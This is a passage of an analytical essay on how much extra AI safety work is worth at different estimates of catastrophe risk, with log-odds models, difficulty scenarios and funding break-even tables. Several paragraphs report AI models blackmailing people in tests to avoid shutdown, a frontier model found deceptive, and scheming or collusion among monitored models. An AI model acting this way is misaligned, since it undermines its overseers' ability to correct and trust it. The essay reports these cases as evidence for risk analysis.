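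This also complicates Christiano's hope that optimists and pessimists could use the bit as a common unit. Two people may agree that a breakthrough would remove one bit of risk in every world they consider possible. But if one holds the beliefs in the first row and the other holds those in the second, the first person's overall risk estimate will fall by one bit and the second's by half a bit. They will seem to disagree about how good the breakthrough is, though they disagree only about how the risk is spread across possible worlds.

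### Anthropic's scenarios and Olah's picture

Several people in AI safety reason about worlds in this way without using the formula. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company describes three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
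- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so the world must not build one.

Anthropic expects safety research to have an "outsized impact" in intermediate scenarios and little effect on the risk in pessimistic ones. This is consistent with p(1 − p), since the risk is close to zero in optimistic scenarios and, unless the world changes course, close to one in pessimistic ones.

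Anthropic still plans for the pessimistic scenarios. In those, it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and sound the alarm, so that institutions can stop the development of dangerous systems. Technical research may have a β of almost zero in such a world, while a convincing warning has a large one. Anthropic also wants to act as though a pessimistic scenario may be real until there is enough evidence against it. The formula doesn't require that rule, but the rule makes sense if mistaking a hard world for an easy one is much worse than the opposite mistake.

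Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, turned the scenarios into a graph. The horizontal axis shows how hard AI safety might be: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, or impossible. (P versus NP is a famous computer science problem about whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.) The curve for Anthropic's view has its main peak between steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one near impossible. Olah described the goal of safety work as "eating marginal probability". Researchers make AI safe in the easiest scenarios not yet solved, then move on to slightly harder ones. The value of each step is the probability that the true difficulty lies in the range it covers.

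The density rule also applies here if each level of difficulty is treated as a separate world. On Anthropic's curve, each additional increment of safety work should become more valuable as work approaches the main peak and less valuable after passing it. Work may never reach the other peak, where safety is nearly impossible.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), by Sammy Martin, defines the steps. At level 1, ordinary training is enough to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At level 2, developers also need to train on people's ratings of the system's behaviour, and at level 6 they need tools that detect deception inside the system. Level 9 requires abandoning today's methods, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The scale only ranks the levels, and Martin suspects large jumps in difficulty after levels 5 and 7. One reader added that progress costs more at each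 higher level, so the same money covers less of the scale.

Martin also raises a problem for Olah's picture. A technique that makes an easy world safe may make a hard one more dangerous, because if it only hides bad behaviour, developers may release a system they should have stopped. Whether such a technique lowers the overall risk depends on the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard world. Suppose the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, and a technique lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.1 in the easy world but raises them by 0.1 in the hard one. If the risk is 20% in the easy world and 95% in the hard one, the overall risk falls by about 0.6 percentage points, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less when the risk is near 100%. But if a clear warning could make governments act in the hard world, so that the risk there is only 70%, the same technique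 raises the overall risk by about 0.25 points.

### How much work, and how many tries?

The forum post mentioned earlier, which estimated how much alignment work remains, gives rough numbers for Olah's labels. Its author used AI models to estimate the person-years behind each project.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | about 3.5 million |
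| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The comparison uses what each field had achieved after a similar amount of work. Engineers had nearly finished the work on steam safety by the 1880s, after 10,000 person-years. Rocketry reached the same total around 1950, when American engineers were still learning from captured German V-2 rockets. The author places AI safety between the two and guesses that it is 10% to 20% complete. P versus NP is near the difficult end of the scale for a different reason. Few person-years have gone into it, but it may need a new idea that extra staff can't speed up.

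Taken literally, these figures imply a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. Someone who spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude in that range, and expected the field to complete 50,000 person-years in time, would put the risk at 62% and expect another thousand person-years to lower it by about 0.7 percentage points. These estimates are far too precise for their inputs, because different AI models gave ranges for past safety work that did not overlap, and the fraction completed is a personal judgement. One reader objected that a modern researcher achieves more in a year than a Victorian engineer did. The author replied that the 10% figure relies mostly on progress in the last five years, so it already allows for much of that gain.

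Measuring difficulty in person-years also leaves out how many attempts people get. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger writes that if developers only need to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is at most as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. Michael Dickens disagrees in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. He points to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, since earlier steam devices hadn't needed any, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot survived, but with an AI much more capable than people, an equally fixable mistake might kill everyone before anyone could fix it.

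Dickens also worries that a company would know how to make its AI safe but skip the work in order to beat a competitor. He puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and today's techniques carry over to far more capable systems. Commenters replied that Olah's axis measures total effort, so a problem that people must solve on the first try belongs further along it.

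That is partly a dispute about labels, but the risk assigned to an easy world affects how much extra work there is worth. At 1%, an easy world has a p(1 − p) of about 0.01, and at 10% it has 0.09. If Dickens is right, extra work in easy worlds is worth nine times as much as it would be at 1%, provided that it is equally tractable. The useful work may be different, though, since better research won't help a company determined to skip it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, and he has written that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%.

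### Evidence about which world this is

During 2025 and early 2026, several researchers came to think it more likely that AI safety is relatively easy. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's models became much better behaved in about six months. The measure was an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third judges the result. Simple changes to training worked well. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being switched off, but such behaviour fell to nearly zero and stayed there.

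A second piece of good news in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is that developers have continued to improve the alignment of AI systems, even though people alone can arguably no longer supervise these systems reliably. The models do not seem to scheme or collude to a significant degree, so developers can use some of them to monitor others.

Some people changed their plans or estimates accordingly. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further alignment progress. If the risk were the same in every scenario he considers possible, that change would make extra work about a third to a fifth as effective in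 the log-odds model. Its effectiveness would fall further if he expects alignment progress to continue.

The case for harder worlds is that the difficult tests haven't happened yet. Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models do. Hubinger has a similar worry about long-horizon training, in which a model learns to pursue goals in the real world over a long time, as the head of a company would. At the start of 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would cause catastrophic misalignment, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route. By then he had lowered his estimate from 5–10% to 1–5% for a different route, in which training a model to predict text is enough to make it dangerous.

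More worrying evidence came in autumn 2026. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The tests caught the problem and the company stopped, as one would hope in a world of intermediate difficulty. But a deceptive frontier model is hard to reconcile with the view that simple fixes are already enough.

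Good behaviour is weak evidence that AI safety is easy if dangerous systems would also behave well. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose someone thinks safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and expects to see well-behaved models with 90% probability if it is easy and 80% if it is hard. Seeing them should lower that person's probability that safety is hard only from 50% to 47%. A larger change requires a test that a dangerous system would be likely to fail.

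Even an easy world might not be safe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) gives about a 90% chance that current AI systems do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of tasks and, if they do, an 80% chance that early superintelligent systems will too. He thinks rare misbehaviour would still leave a misalignment risk above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, attributing most of the risk to systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. If Subramani is right, some of the evidence for an easy world is really evidence for one where extra work still matters.

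### What it is worth to find out

Finding out which world is real reduces risk only by letting people choose better work. For the person who assigns 80% probability to doomed worlds and 20% to worlds at even odds, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05. A perfect test would change this to zero or 0.25. A funder could then spend the money elsewhere if the result was zero, or concentrate it on safety if the result was 0.25, where it would achieve five times the average.

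*Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most* makes a stronger case for research into alignment's difficulty. The forum post measures difficulty as the ratio of the time humanity would take to build human-level AI if it waited until it was over 95% confident of safety to the time it will take in practice. The views of people who consider alignment trivial imply a ratio of about 1, those of leading labs 1.1 to 1.5, and those of many MIRI researchers 2 or more. The post suggests that humanity should probably continue developing AI if alignment is easy. If alignment will stay out of reach for fifty years, the post says, stopping is the only sensible option, and the most urgent job is to convince everyone of that.

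The table uses made-up risks of catastrophe under two policies to show when it helps to know how difficult AI safety is. A halt is the riskier policy if safety is easy, because less careful developers might ignore it and take the lead.

| | Continue development | Attempt a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 5% | 15% |
| Hard world | 95% | 60% |

If the two worlds are equally likely, continuing development has an average risk of 50% and a halt has 37.5%, so a halt is better. A perfect test of which world is real would lower the risk to 32.5%, by allowing development to continue in the easy world. A test that is right 90% of the time would lower it to about 34.8%. A test that is right 70% of the time would not lower it at all, because even when the test indicates the easy world, the chance that it is wrong is high enough that a halt is still better.

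The post argues that showing alignment to be hard may be much easier than solving it, since small systems could reveal the same kinds of failure as large ones. One commenter suggested that Olah may instead have in mind solving the easier problems first and watching how fast progress slows. The post's author doubted this would work, because getting models to say pleasant things reveals little about whether they will behave well in situations unlike their training. Hubinger recommends deliberately creating misaligned models, both to find treatments and to produce evidence that the hard problems are real. That research could be worthwhile whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

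### If the outcome is already settled

In a 2024 forum discussion, a participant asked Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, why he works on AI safety at all. They had been debating whether luckier versions of humanity, in other branches of a quantum multiverse, might rescue this one. Soares had suggested that if humanity is on course to fail, the chance of small random events in its last years saving it might be below one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in forty billion trillion. The questioner thought that anyone who believed this should buy malaria nets instead of working on AI safety.

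Soares replied that the outcome is probably overdetermined, but that nobody yet knows in which direction. For example, people don't know how readily the public will respond to arguments or how sensibly governments will react. He saw no reason to give up merely because physics may already have fixed the outcome.

He is right about determinism. A person's decision can be one of the causes that fix the outcome, even if physics also fixes the decision. The variance formula doesn't contradict this, but its worlds have to be broad enough to leave both luck and other people's choices open. If worlds are divided so finely that each is certain to end in catastrophe or survival, the average of p(1 − p) is zero, which seems to imply that extra work makes no difference. But at that level of detail the log-odds model no longer describes how work helps, because extra work would turn a few doomed worlds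 into safe ones, which no finite shift in log-odds can do.

The questioner had a better argument about sensitivity. Each year there is perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone important to AI safety dies, falls seriously ill or loses their career to a scandal, so chance affects how much safety work people do. If such changes make almost no difference to humanity's prospects, then a year of Soares's work can't make much difference either. Greenblatt made a similar argument based on how chance events decide who is born.

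Soares accepted that some plausible worlds are much more sensitive than this. He explained that his tiny figure was for people about to die in a world already doomed, and that random events have more influence the further back one goes. He also agreed that his choices have a purpose because of the worlds where survival depends on them. That answers the question in principle, but leaves open how likely those worlds are. Someone who gives them a 2% chance, puts survival in them at even odds and considers the outcome settled in all other worlds has an average p(1 − p) of 0.005, a fiftieth of the maximum. Whether that is enough to prefer safety work to malaria nets depends on the funding bar.

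### Planning for the worlds that matter

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues instead that safety researchers should concentrate on the worlds where the usual engineering method fails for AI. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that where this works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway.

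The first half of that argument matches the formula, because a world with little risk leaves little to gain. But a world where the usual method fails may offer equally little if nothing else works there. In a discussion of the argument, Wentworth said he puts nearly all his probability on worlds where the method fails. If he is wrong, he expects ordinary commercial engineering to be enough, because he thinks humanity is unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin. Another participant replied that the worlds in between may still be the best ones to aim for, even if their probability is only 5%.

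Whether Wentworth or the other participant is right depends on how high the risk is in the hard worlds. Suppose the hard worlds have a 90% probability, and the worlds in between have a 5% probability and a 50% risk. If the risk in the hard worlds is 95%, they contribute 0.043 to the average of p(1 − p) and the worlds in between contribute 0.0125, which supports Wentworth. If the risk in the hard worlds is 99.9%, their contribution falls to 0.0009, and the other participant is right. Both calculations assume equal tractability, which neither participant had claimed.

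*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that Wentworth treats the worlds as fixed, when people's actions before advanced AI arrives can affect which one they end up in. The variance formula also treats them as fixed. For the pessimist with 80% doomed worlds and 20% at even odds, work with a β of 0.1 lowers the headline risk by half a percentage point. A policy that moved one percentage point of probability from the doomed worlds to the even ones, perhaps by making AI development gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, would lower it by the same amount.

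None of this justifies assuming that a convenient world is real. Yudkowsky's dialogue about drones warned that such assumptions multiply, and his 2022 essay adds that plans built on them often do harm. Supporters of such plans can dismiss any objection by saying that humanity is doomed otherwise, and the plans draw people away from more realistic work. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people faced their real situation and were ready to use unexpected luck. Jeffrey Ladish prefers a more hopeful phrase from card games, "play to your outs", meaning to play for the cards that could still win. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he accepts that this could encourage people to rely on "comfortable improbabilities", and says they must first find real outs.

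Keeping the probabilities in the calculation guards against the mistake of assuming that a convenient world is real. Suppose one project would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in a world that has a 2% chance of being real, and do nothing elsewhere. Another would lower it by one point in worlds with a combined probability of 50%. Someone who assumes that the 2% world is real will think the first project is at least twenty times better, but its expected benefit is 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the second.

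## How pessimistic must a funder be before AI safety stops being worth funding?

To choose between two AI safety projects, a funder only has to compare the percentage points that each would remove from the risk. A funder who could also spend the money on malaria nets or pandemic prevention has to know what a percentage point is worth. On the log-odds model, a grant is worth making if

β · p(1 − p) · V / c > B

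Here β is the amount by which the whole grant lowers the natural log-odds of catastrophe, V is the value of survival, c is the cost in dollars, and B is the funding bar. If V counts years of life, B is the number of years of life that a dollar buys at the best alternative. (Someone who is unsure which of several worlds is real should use the average of p(1 − p) across them.)

### The break-even estimate

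Suppose a grant would be k times as good as the bar if the risk were 50%. Since p(1 − p) is a quarter at that point, the grant is 4k · p(1 − p) times as good as the bar at any other risk. It only just meets the bar when

p = ½ · [1 ± √(1 − 1/k)]

If k is 25, the square root is 0.98 and the solutions are 99% and 1%. The funder should make the grant if the risk of catastrophe is between them.

| At 50%, the grant is this many times as good as the bar | A pessimist stops funding above | An optimist stops funding below |
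|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 99.975% | 0.025% |

From the second row down, the pessimist's break-even chance of survival is close to 1/(4k), so a grant ten times as good breaks even at about a tenth of the chance of survival. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of the chance of catastrophe should fund only grants that would be at least about 2,500 times as good as the bar if the odds were even. With Musk's estimate of 20%, grants would have to be only 1.6 times as good.

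The other terms in the rule are much harder to estimate than this precision suggests. A funder's guess at β could easily be ten times too high or too low. A grant that seems 25 times as good as the bar may then be 2.5 or 250 times as good, so the pessimist's break-even could be anywhere from 89% to 99.9%. But raising the risk estimate from 50% to 90% divides the grant's value by only 2.8. Unless p is extreme, a funder will usually learn more by studying the grant than by refining p.

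The value of survival is even more uncertain. The eight billion people alive today might have about 40 years left each, or 320 billion years of life in total. A thousand more centuries with the same population would add 800 trillion, about 2,500 times as much. If a grant breaks even at a 99% risk of catastrophe when the funder counts only living people, it breaks even at 99.9996% when the funder also counts those future lives. Funders who give full weight to future generations will therefore almost never stop funding AI safety because of pessimism alone, unless they doubt that surviving AI would lead to a long future. They may still distrust a calculation that multiplies an enormous benefit by a tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging.

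### Malaria nets as the alternative

Funders who count only living people can use health charities as a benchmark. *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work on existential risk, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its best options save a year of life for about $100. At that price, 320 billion years of life would cost $32 trillion. To match those charities, a $1 billion AI safety programme therefore has to lower p by 1/32,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. This means removing only about 0.0002 bits if the risk is 50%, but 0.005 bits, 25 times as much, if the risk is 99%.

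Extreme pessimism can thus put malaria prevention ahead of AI safety, but people also choose malaria prevention for other reasons. In a forum essay, someone who works on AI safety explains why they give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. They start from a modest 6% risk and suppose that some measures could cut it by a tenth. They allow a 10% chance that people can identify those measures and a 10% chance that they then carry them out. The expected fall in p is therefore 0.006 percentage points, equivalent to saving 480,000 lives. At $4,000 a life, AI safety is the better buy only if the whole effort costs less than $1.92 billion.

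The essay argues that both 10% figures are too generous, because AI may turn out to be safe anyway, and if it is not, humanity may already be doomed. This pessimism is about β and how many worlds are still open, and has little to do with a high p. The steps are also guesses, and adding another 10% step would cut the break-even cost to $192 million.

In the log-odds model, if β stayed the same as p changed, the effort would be worth up to $8.5 billion at a risk of 50%, about $340 million at 99%, and about $34 million at 99.9%. If it cost $1 billion, it would do more good per dollar than malaria nets at any risk between about 3% and 97%.

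A high risk of AI catastrophe also makes malaria nets less valuable, which partly offsets the fall in the value of safety work. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* suggests recalculating GiveWell's figures for people who expect AI to end the world soon, starting with life expectancy. Suppose a net saves a child who would live another 60 years without an AI catastrophe, and any catastrophe would come in ten years. At a 50% risk, the child can expect 35 more years, and at 99% only 10.5. The bar that nets set for safety grants is therefore less than a third as high at 99% as at 50%. With this adjustment, a grant 25 times as good as nets at a 50% risk breaks even with them at 99.7% instead of 99%.

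### Other existential risks as the alternative

Pessimism about AI has the opposite effect when the alternative is to reduce another existential risk. Let r be the probability that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity, and suppose it is independent of AI. Humanity survives both dangers with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). A unit of work on each adds

AI work: β · p(1 − p)(1 − r)

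work on the other risk: β · r(1 − r)(1 − p)

Dividing the gain from AI work by the gain from work on the other risk gives p/r. With AI risk at 90% and the other risk at 10%, the overall chance of survival is 9%. A β of 0.1 raises this by about 0.8 percentage points if applied to AI risk, and by about 0.09 points if applied to the other risk. AI work therefore adds nine times as much, even though p(1 − p) and r(1 − r) are both 0.09.

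The asymmetry arises because surviving a pandemic matters little if AI will probably destroy humanity anyway, whereas if humanity survives AI, it has a good chance of surviving everything else. If AI risk were 99% and the other risk 1%, AI work would add 99 times as much to the chance of survival as work on the other risk. A pessimist who gives up on AI therefore has no reason, on this model, to switch to another existential risk with the same β. Both kinds of work lose most of their value as p approaches one, but work on the other risk loses more.

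*Summary* describes Thorstad's version of this argument. A 1% relative cut in biological risk lowers total risk by 1% if there are no other risks, but by much less if biological risk is only a small share of the total. A pandemic project could still beat AI work if it had a much larger β, or if it prevented outbreaks that would kill millions without threatening humanity's survival.

People often get this kind of comparison wrong. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, 2025) studied how to divide a budget among several independent dangers. In their model, each dollar spent on a danger raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed number of percentage points, which they call its addressability, a. If s is the current chance of surviving a danger, the next dollar is best spent on the danger with the lowest s/a.

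In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first change more than doubles overall survival, to 3.6%, while the second only doubles it, to 3.2%. Their rule can also be applied to the log-odds model. For AI, s is 1 − p and a is βp(1 − p), so s/a is 1/(βp), which is lowest for the largest risk if β is the same for every risk.

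In the experiments, American members of the public played the director of an organisation that works to prevent extinction. Each participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, in six problems drawn from a set of 120. Across the three versions of the task, 2,072 people finished and passed an attention check. They responded fairly well to how much money would help against each disaster (its addressability), but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers. Its weight on the chance of survival was about a quarter of the weight that matched the best allocations, while its weight on addressability was four-fifths of the matching weight.

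Better wording did not help. One version described each disaster by the chance of avoiding it, and another also showed the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. That factor matters most, yet 59% of people shown it failed the attention check, compared with about 35% in the original version. Those who passed still made much the same mistakes.

Professional funders might do better, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers. They also note that real spending usually has diminishing returns. The mistake matters little when every danger is small, because adding a percentage point to a 90% chance of surviving one danger raises overall survival only 1.1 times as much as adding it to a 99% chance. It could matter far more for an AI pessimist. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its overall chance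 of survival, so that nobody has to compare projects one at a time.

### When a high risk also makes survival worth less

The funding rule treats V as fixed. Howes' example of a yearly extinction risk already showed that this assumption can fail, and Thorstad builds a larger argument on that point in *High risk, low reward*. He assumes that each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r, forever. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at 0.1%.

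Suppose someone can reduce only this century's risk. Cutting it by a fraction f is worth fv whatever r is, so halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. Cutting it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth more when the risk is low, because humanity then has a longer future to protect. The same cut in points is worth a hundred times as much at 0.2% as at 20%. Pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk even more if later centuries are worth more. If their value grows steadily, a 10% relative cut is worth half as much as this century at a risk of 20% and fifty times as much as this century at 0.2%.

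Thorstad does not use log-odds, but combining the two models is easy. A unit of work lowers this century's risk by βr(1 − r), and surviving the century is worth v/r, so the gain is

β · v · (1 − r)

If a funder expects the danger from AI to return every century at the same level, the value of safety work no longer peaks at a risk of 50%. The same work is worth 1.8 times as much at a risk of 10% as it is at 50%, and a fifth as much at 90% as at 50%. Such a funder should therefore value safety work most when the risk is low.

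Thorstad also considers what happens if the danger eventually passes. Suppose the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and then drops to a very low level, so that reaching safety is worth a large amount S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth roughly

r(1 − r)^(N − 1) · f · S

He compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. One is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. The other is in danger for a year and is so unlikely to survive that it makes more sense to enjoy the time left. Suppose the risk is 20% a century and later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts for twenty.

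With a steady shift in log-odds, f becomes β(1 − r) and the gain is βr(1 − r)^N · S. The gain peaks at r = 1/(N + 1). If the danger comes only once, N is 1 and the peak is back at 50%. The peak is at 33% if the danger lasts for two centuries and 17% if it lasts for five.

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the model Thorstad builds on to argue against optimists who ignore existential risk because they think it is small. A low risk means a long future, so halving it is worth as much as halving a high one. If someone could halve the risk in every century, a low starting risk would make the work even more valuable, as in Howes' example. Both low and high risk therefore justify some work, though neither makes it overwhelmingly important in this simple model.

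Ord thinks the risk is high now but could fall. In that case, he says, the higher the risk, the more it matters to reduce it, as most people would expect. This assumes that halving the risk is about equally hard at any level. But he makes an exception for a risk like 99.999%, which may mean that catastrophe is "overdetermined". He then suggests using log-odds to measure how hard the risk is to change. Koehler raises the possibility that a very high risk might even be easier to halve, if it came from people doing something obviously foolish.

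Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He examines arguments that humanity will become wiser, or will spend more on safety as it gets richer, and finds them too weak to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. He adds that if new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology may be worse. However, he leaves out the argument that advanced AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing such risks. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that this is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another replied that it is unproven that an AI could fix everything permanently, and that the idea would need a paper of its own.

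Even a small chance of lasting safety can make the future very valuable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. Suppose someone thinks that, if humanity survives this century, there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it settles at 0.01%. The likely case adds about five centuries to the expected length of the future, and the unlikely case adds about a hundred. The reply is correct, but it makes V depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

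For AI, the answer again depends on why the funder is pessimistic. Someone who puts the risk at 95% because aligning the first superintelligent systems looks like an exceptionally hard technical problem may expect a safe and very long future if people solve it. In that case V doesn't depend on p. Someone who gives the same figure because governments and companies are reckless should expect them to be reckless with the next dangerous technology too. Avoiding an AI catastrophe may then only postpone catastrophe, unless safety work also makes institutions more careful.

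### How funders have used risk estimates

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund put the risk of existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming people develop human-level AI by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and anyone whose analysis moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

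| Risk estimate | Prize | p(1 − p) | Marginal effect compared with 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 million | 0.029 | 0.23 times |
| 7% | $500,000 | 0.065 | 0.51 times |
| 15% | starting point | 0.128 | the same |
| 35% | $500,000 | 0.228 | 1.8 times |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 0.188 | 1.5 times |

On the log-odds model, the prizes for lower estimates make sense, because each step down greatly reduces the value of safety grants. The prizes for higher estimates fit less well. Moving to 75% would change the value of a small grant less than moving to 35%, yet the prize was three times as large. At 85%, the grant would be worth the same as at 15%. The larger prize would make more sense to a funder who believed that safety work removes a fixed share of the risk, since a grant would then be worth five times as much at 75% as at 15%. Beckstead gave more general reasons: large changes in probability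 have clearer consequences for the fund's work, they are easier to recognise, and fewer people attempt them.

The contest also offered $500,000 for moving the probability of human-level AI by 2043 from 20% to 10% or 45%. That probability affects the value of safety work more simply. If AI of this kind never arrives, the work prevents nothing, so the expected benefit is proportional to the chance that it does. For a funder interested only in the period before 2043, moving from 20% to 45% would multiply the value of safety work by 2.25, more than any possible increase in the 15% figure. (That figure can raise p(1 − p) at most 1.96 times, by moving to 50%.)

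FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. Its staff judges put the same conditional risk between about 5% and about 50%. On the log-odds model, the most worried judge should have valued an extra unit of safety work about five times as highly as the least worried one. Essays could also win by changing the shape of a judge's beliefs without moving the central estimate. This rule is sensible because the same central estimate can come from worlds where extra work helps a lot or hardly at all.

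*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest drew 135 entries. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

More recent statements by funders concern money and staff more than p. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". Coefficient Giving also says it can typically recommend that outside donors fund grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants made by Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This compares AI safety grants with each other, so p(1 − p) appears on both sides and cancels. If the comparison is right, even an extreme pessimist can use it to choose among AI safety grants, but not to decide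 whether to fund AI safety at all.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists rough figures for the main funders, which add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. If returns diminish as in the ratio form of the contest model, tripling total funding makes the next dollar about a third as effective. A grant that was 25 times as good as malaria nets at even odds of catastrophe would then be about eight times as good, and a pessimist should stop funding it when they put the chance of catastrophe at 97% instead of 99%.

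Money may also no longer limit the field. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have too few advisers to find and check projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If that is right, c in the funding rule should include the grantmaker's time as well as dollars. A small grant could pass the rule on dollars alone and still be a poor use of the weeks needed to assess it.

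### Does the exact estimate matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* challenges readers to name a project they would fund if the risk of AI catastrophe were 1–10% but not if it were 90–99%, or the reverse. Its author would fund every promising project at any of these levels, roughly in proportion to its promise. A commenter who sets priorities professionally replied that risk estimates help funders set budgets and funding bars across causes. People can also need the estimates to judge whether an action helps or harms, for example when a company decides how long to delay a system for safety testing.

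A delay of this kind meets the post's challenge. Suppose it would remove one bit of AI risk but add a separate one-percentage-point chance that a hostile rival gets ahead and causes an equally bad catastrophe. If the AI risk is 1%, the delay lowers it by about half a point, which is not worth the added danger. If the AI risk is 90%, the delay raises overall survival from 10% to 18%. The delay breaks even at a risk of 2%, so two people who both think the risk is small could reasonably disagree about the delay.

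For an ordinary grant, though, the post is largely right about the middle of the range, where the marginal effect changes little and few funders could estimate β well enough for the difference to affect their decisions. Precision matters more near the ends. If a grant is 25 times as good as the funding bar at even odds, a funder has to distinguish 99% from 99.9% to know whether it is still worth making.

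Another commenter thought a funder needs to know only the order of magnitude of the risk, but also how much work can change it. The post's author agreed, and didn't know of any work that directly estimated how much different projects could reduce the risk. Such estimates would help funders more than further surveys of p, at least while most funders put p between 10% and 90%.

### Whether a high estimate helps an applicant

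Grant applicants have reasons to present their risk estimates selectively. A high figure may get a funder's attention, and the post on precise estimates accepts that p(doom) has a promotional role. But an applicant who reports 99% invites the funder to ask why the project would make any difference. On the log-odds model, a project with a given β looks best when the reported risk is about 50%.

Funders should mostly ignore an applicant's risk estimate, because the rule uses the funder's own p. The applicant's estimate matters only as evidence, and it can raise or lower the grant's value depending on how the funder interprets the disagreement. Suppose a funder who puts the risk at 20% reads an application from someone who puts it at 99%, and decides that each is equally likely to be right. The funder's overall estimate rises to about 60%. If the funder treats 60% as the risk in every world,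 p(1 − p) rises from 0.16 to 0.24 and the grant looks about 50% more valuable. If the funder instead thinks the true risk is either 20% or 99%, the average of p(1 − p) falls to 0.085 and the grant loses almost half its value.

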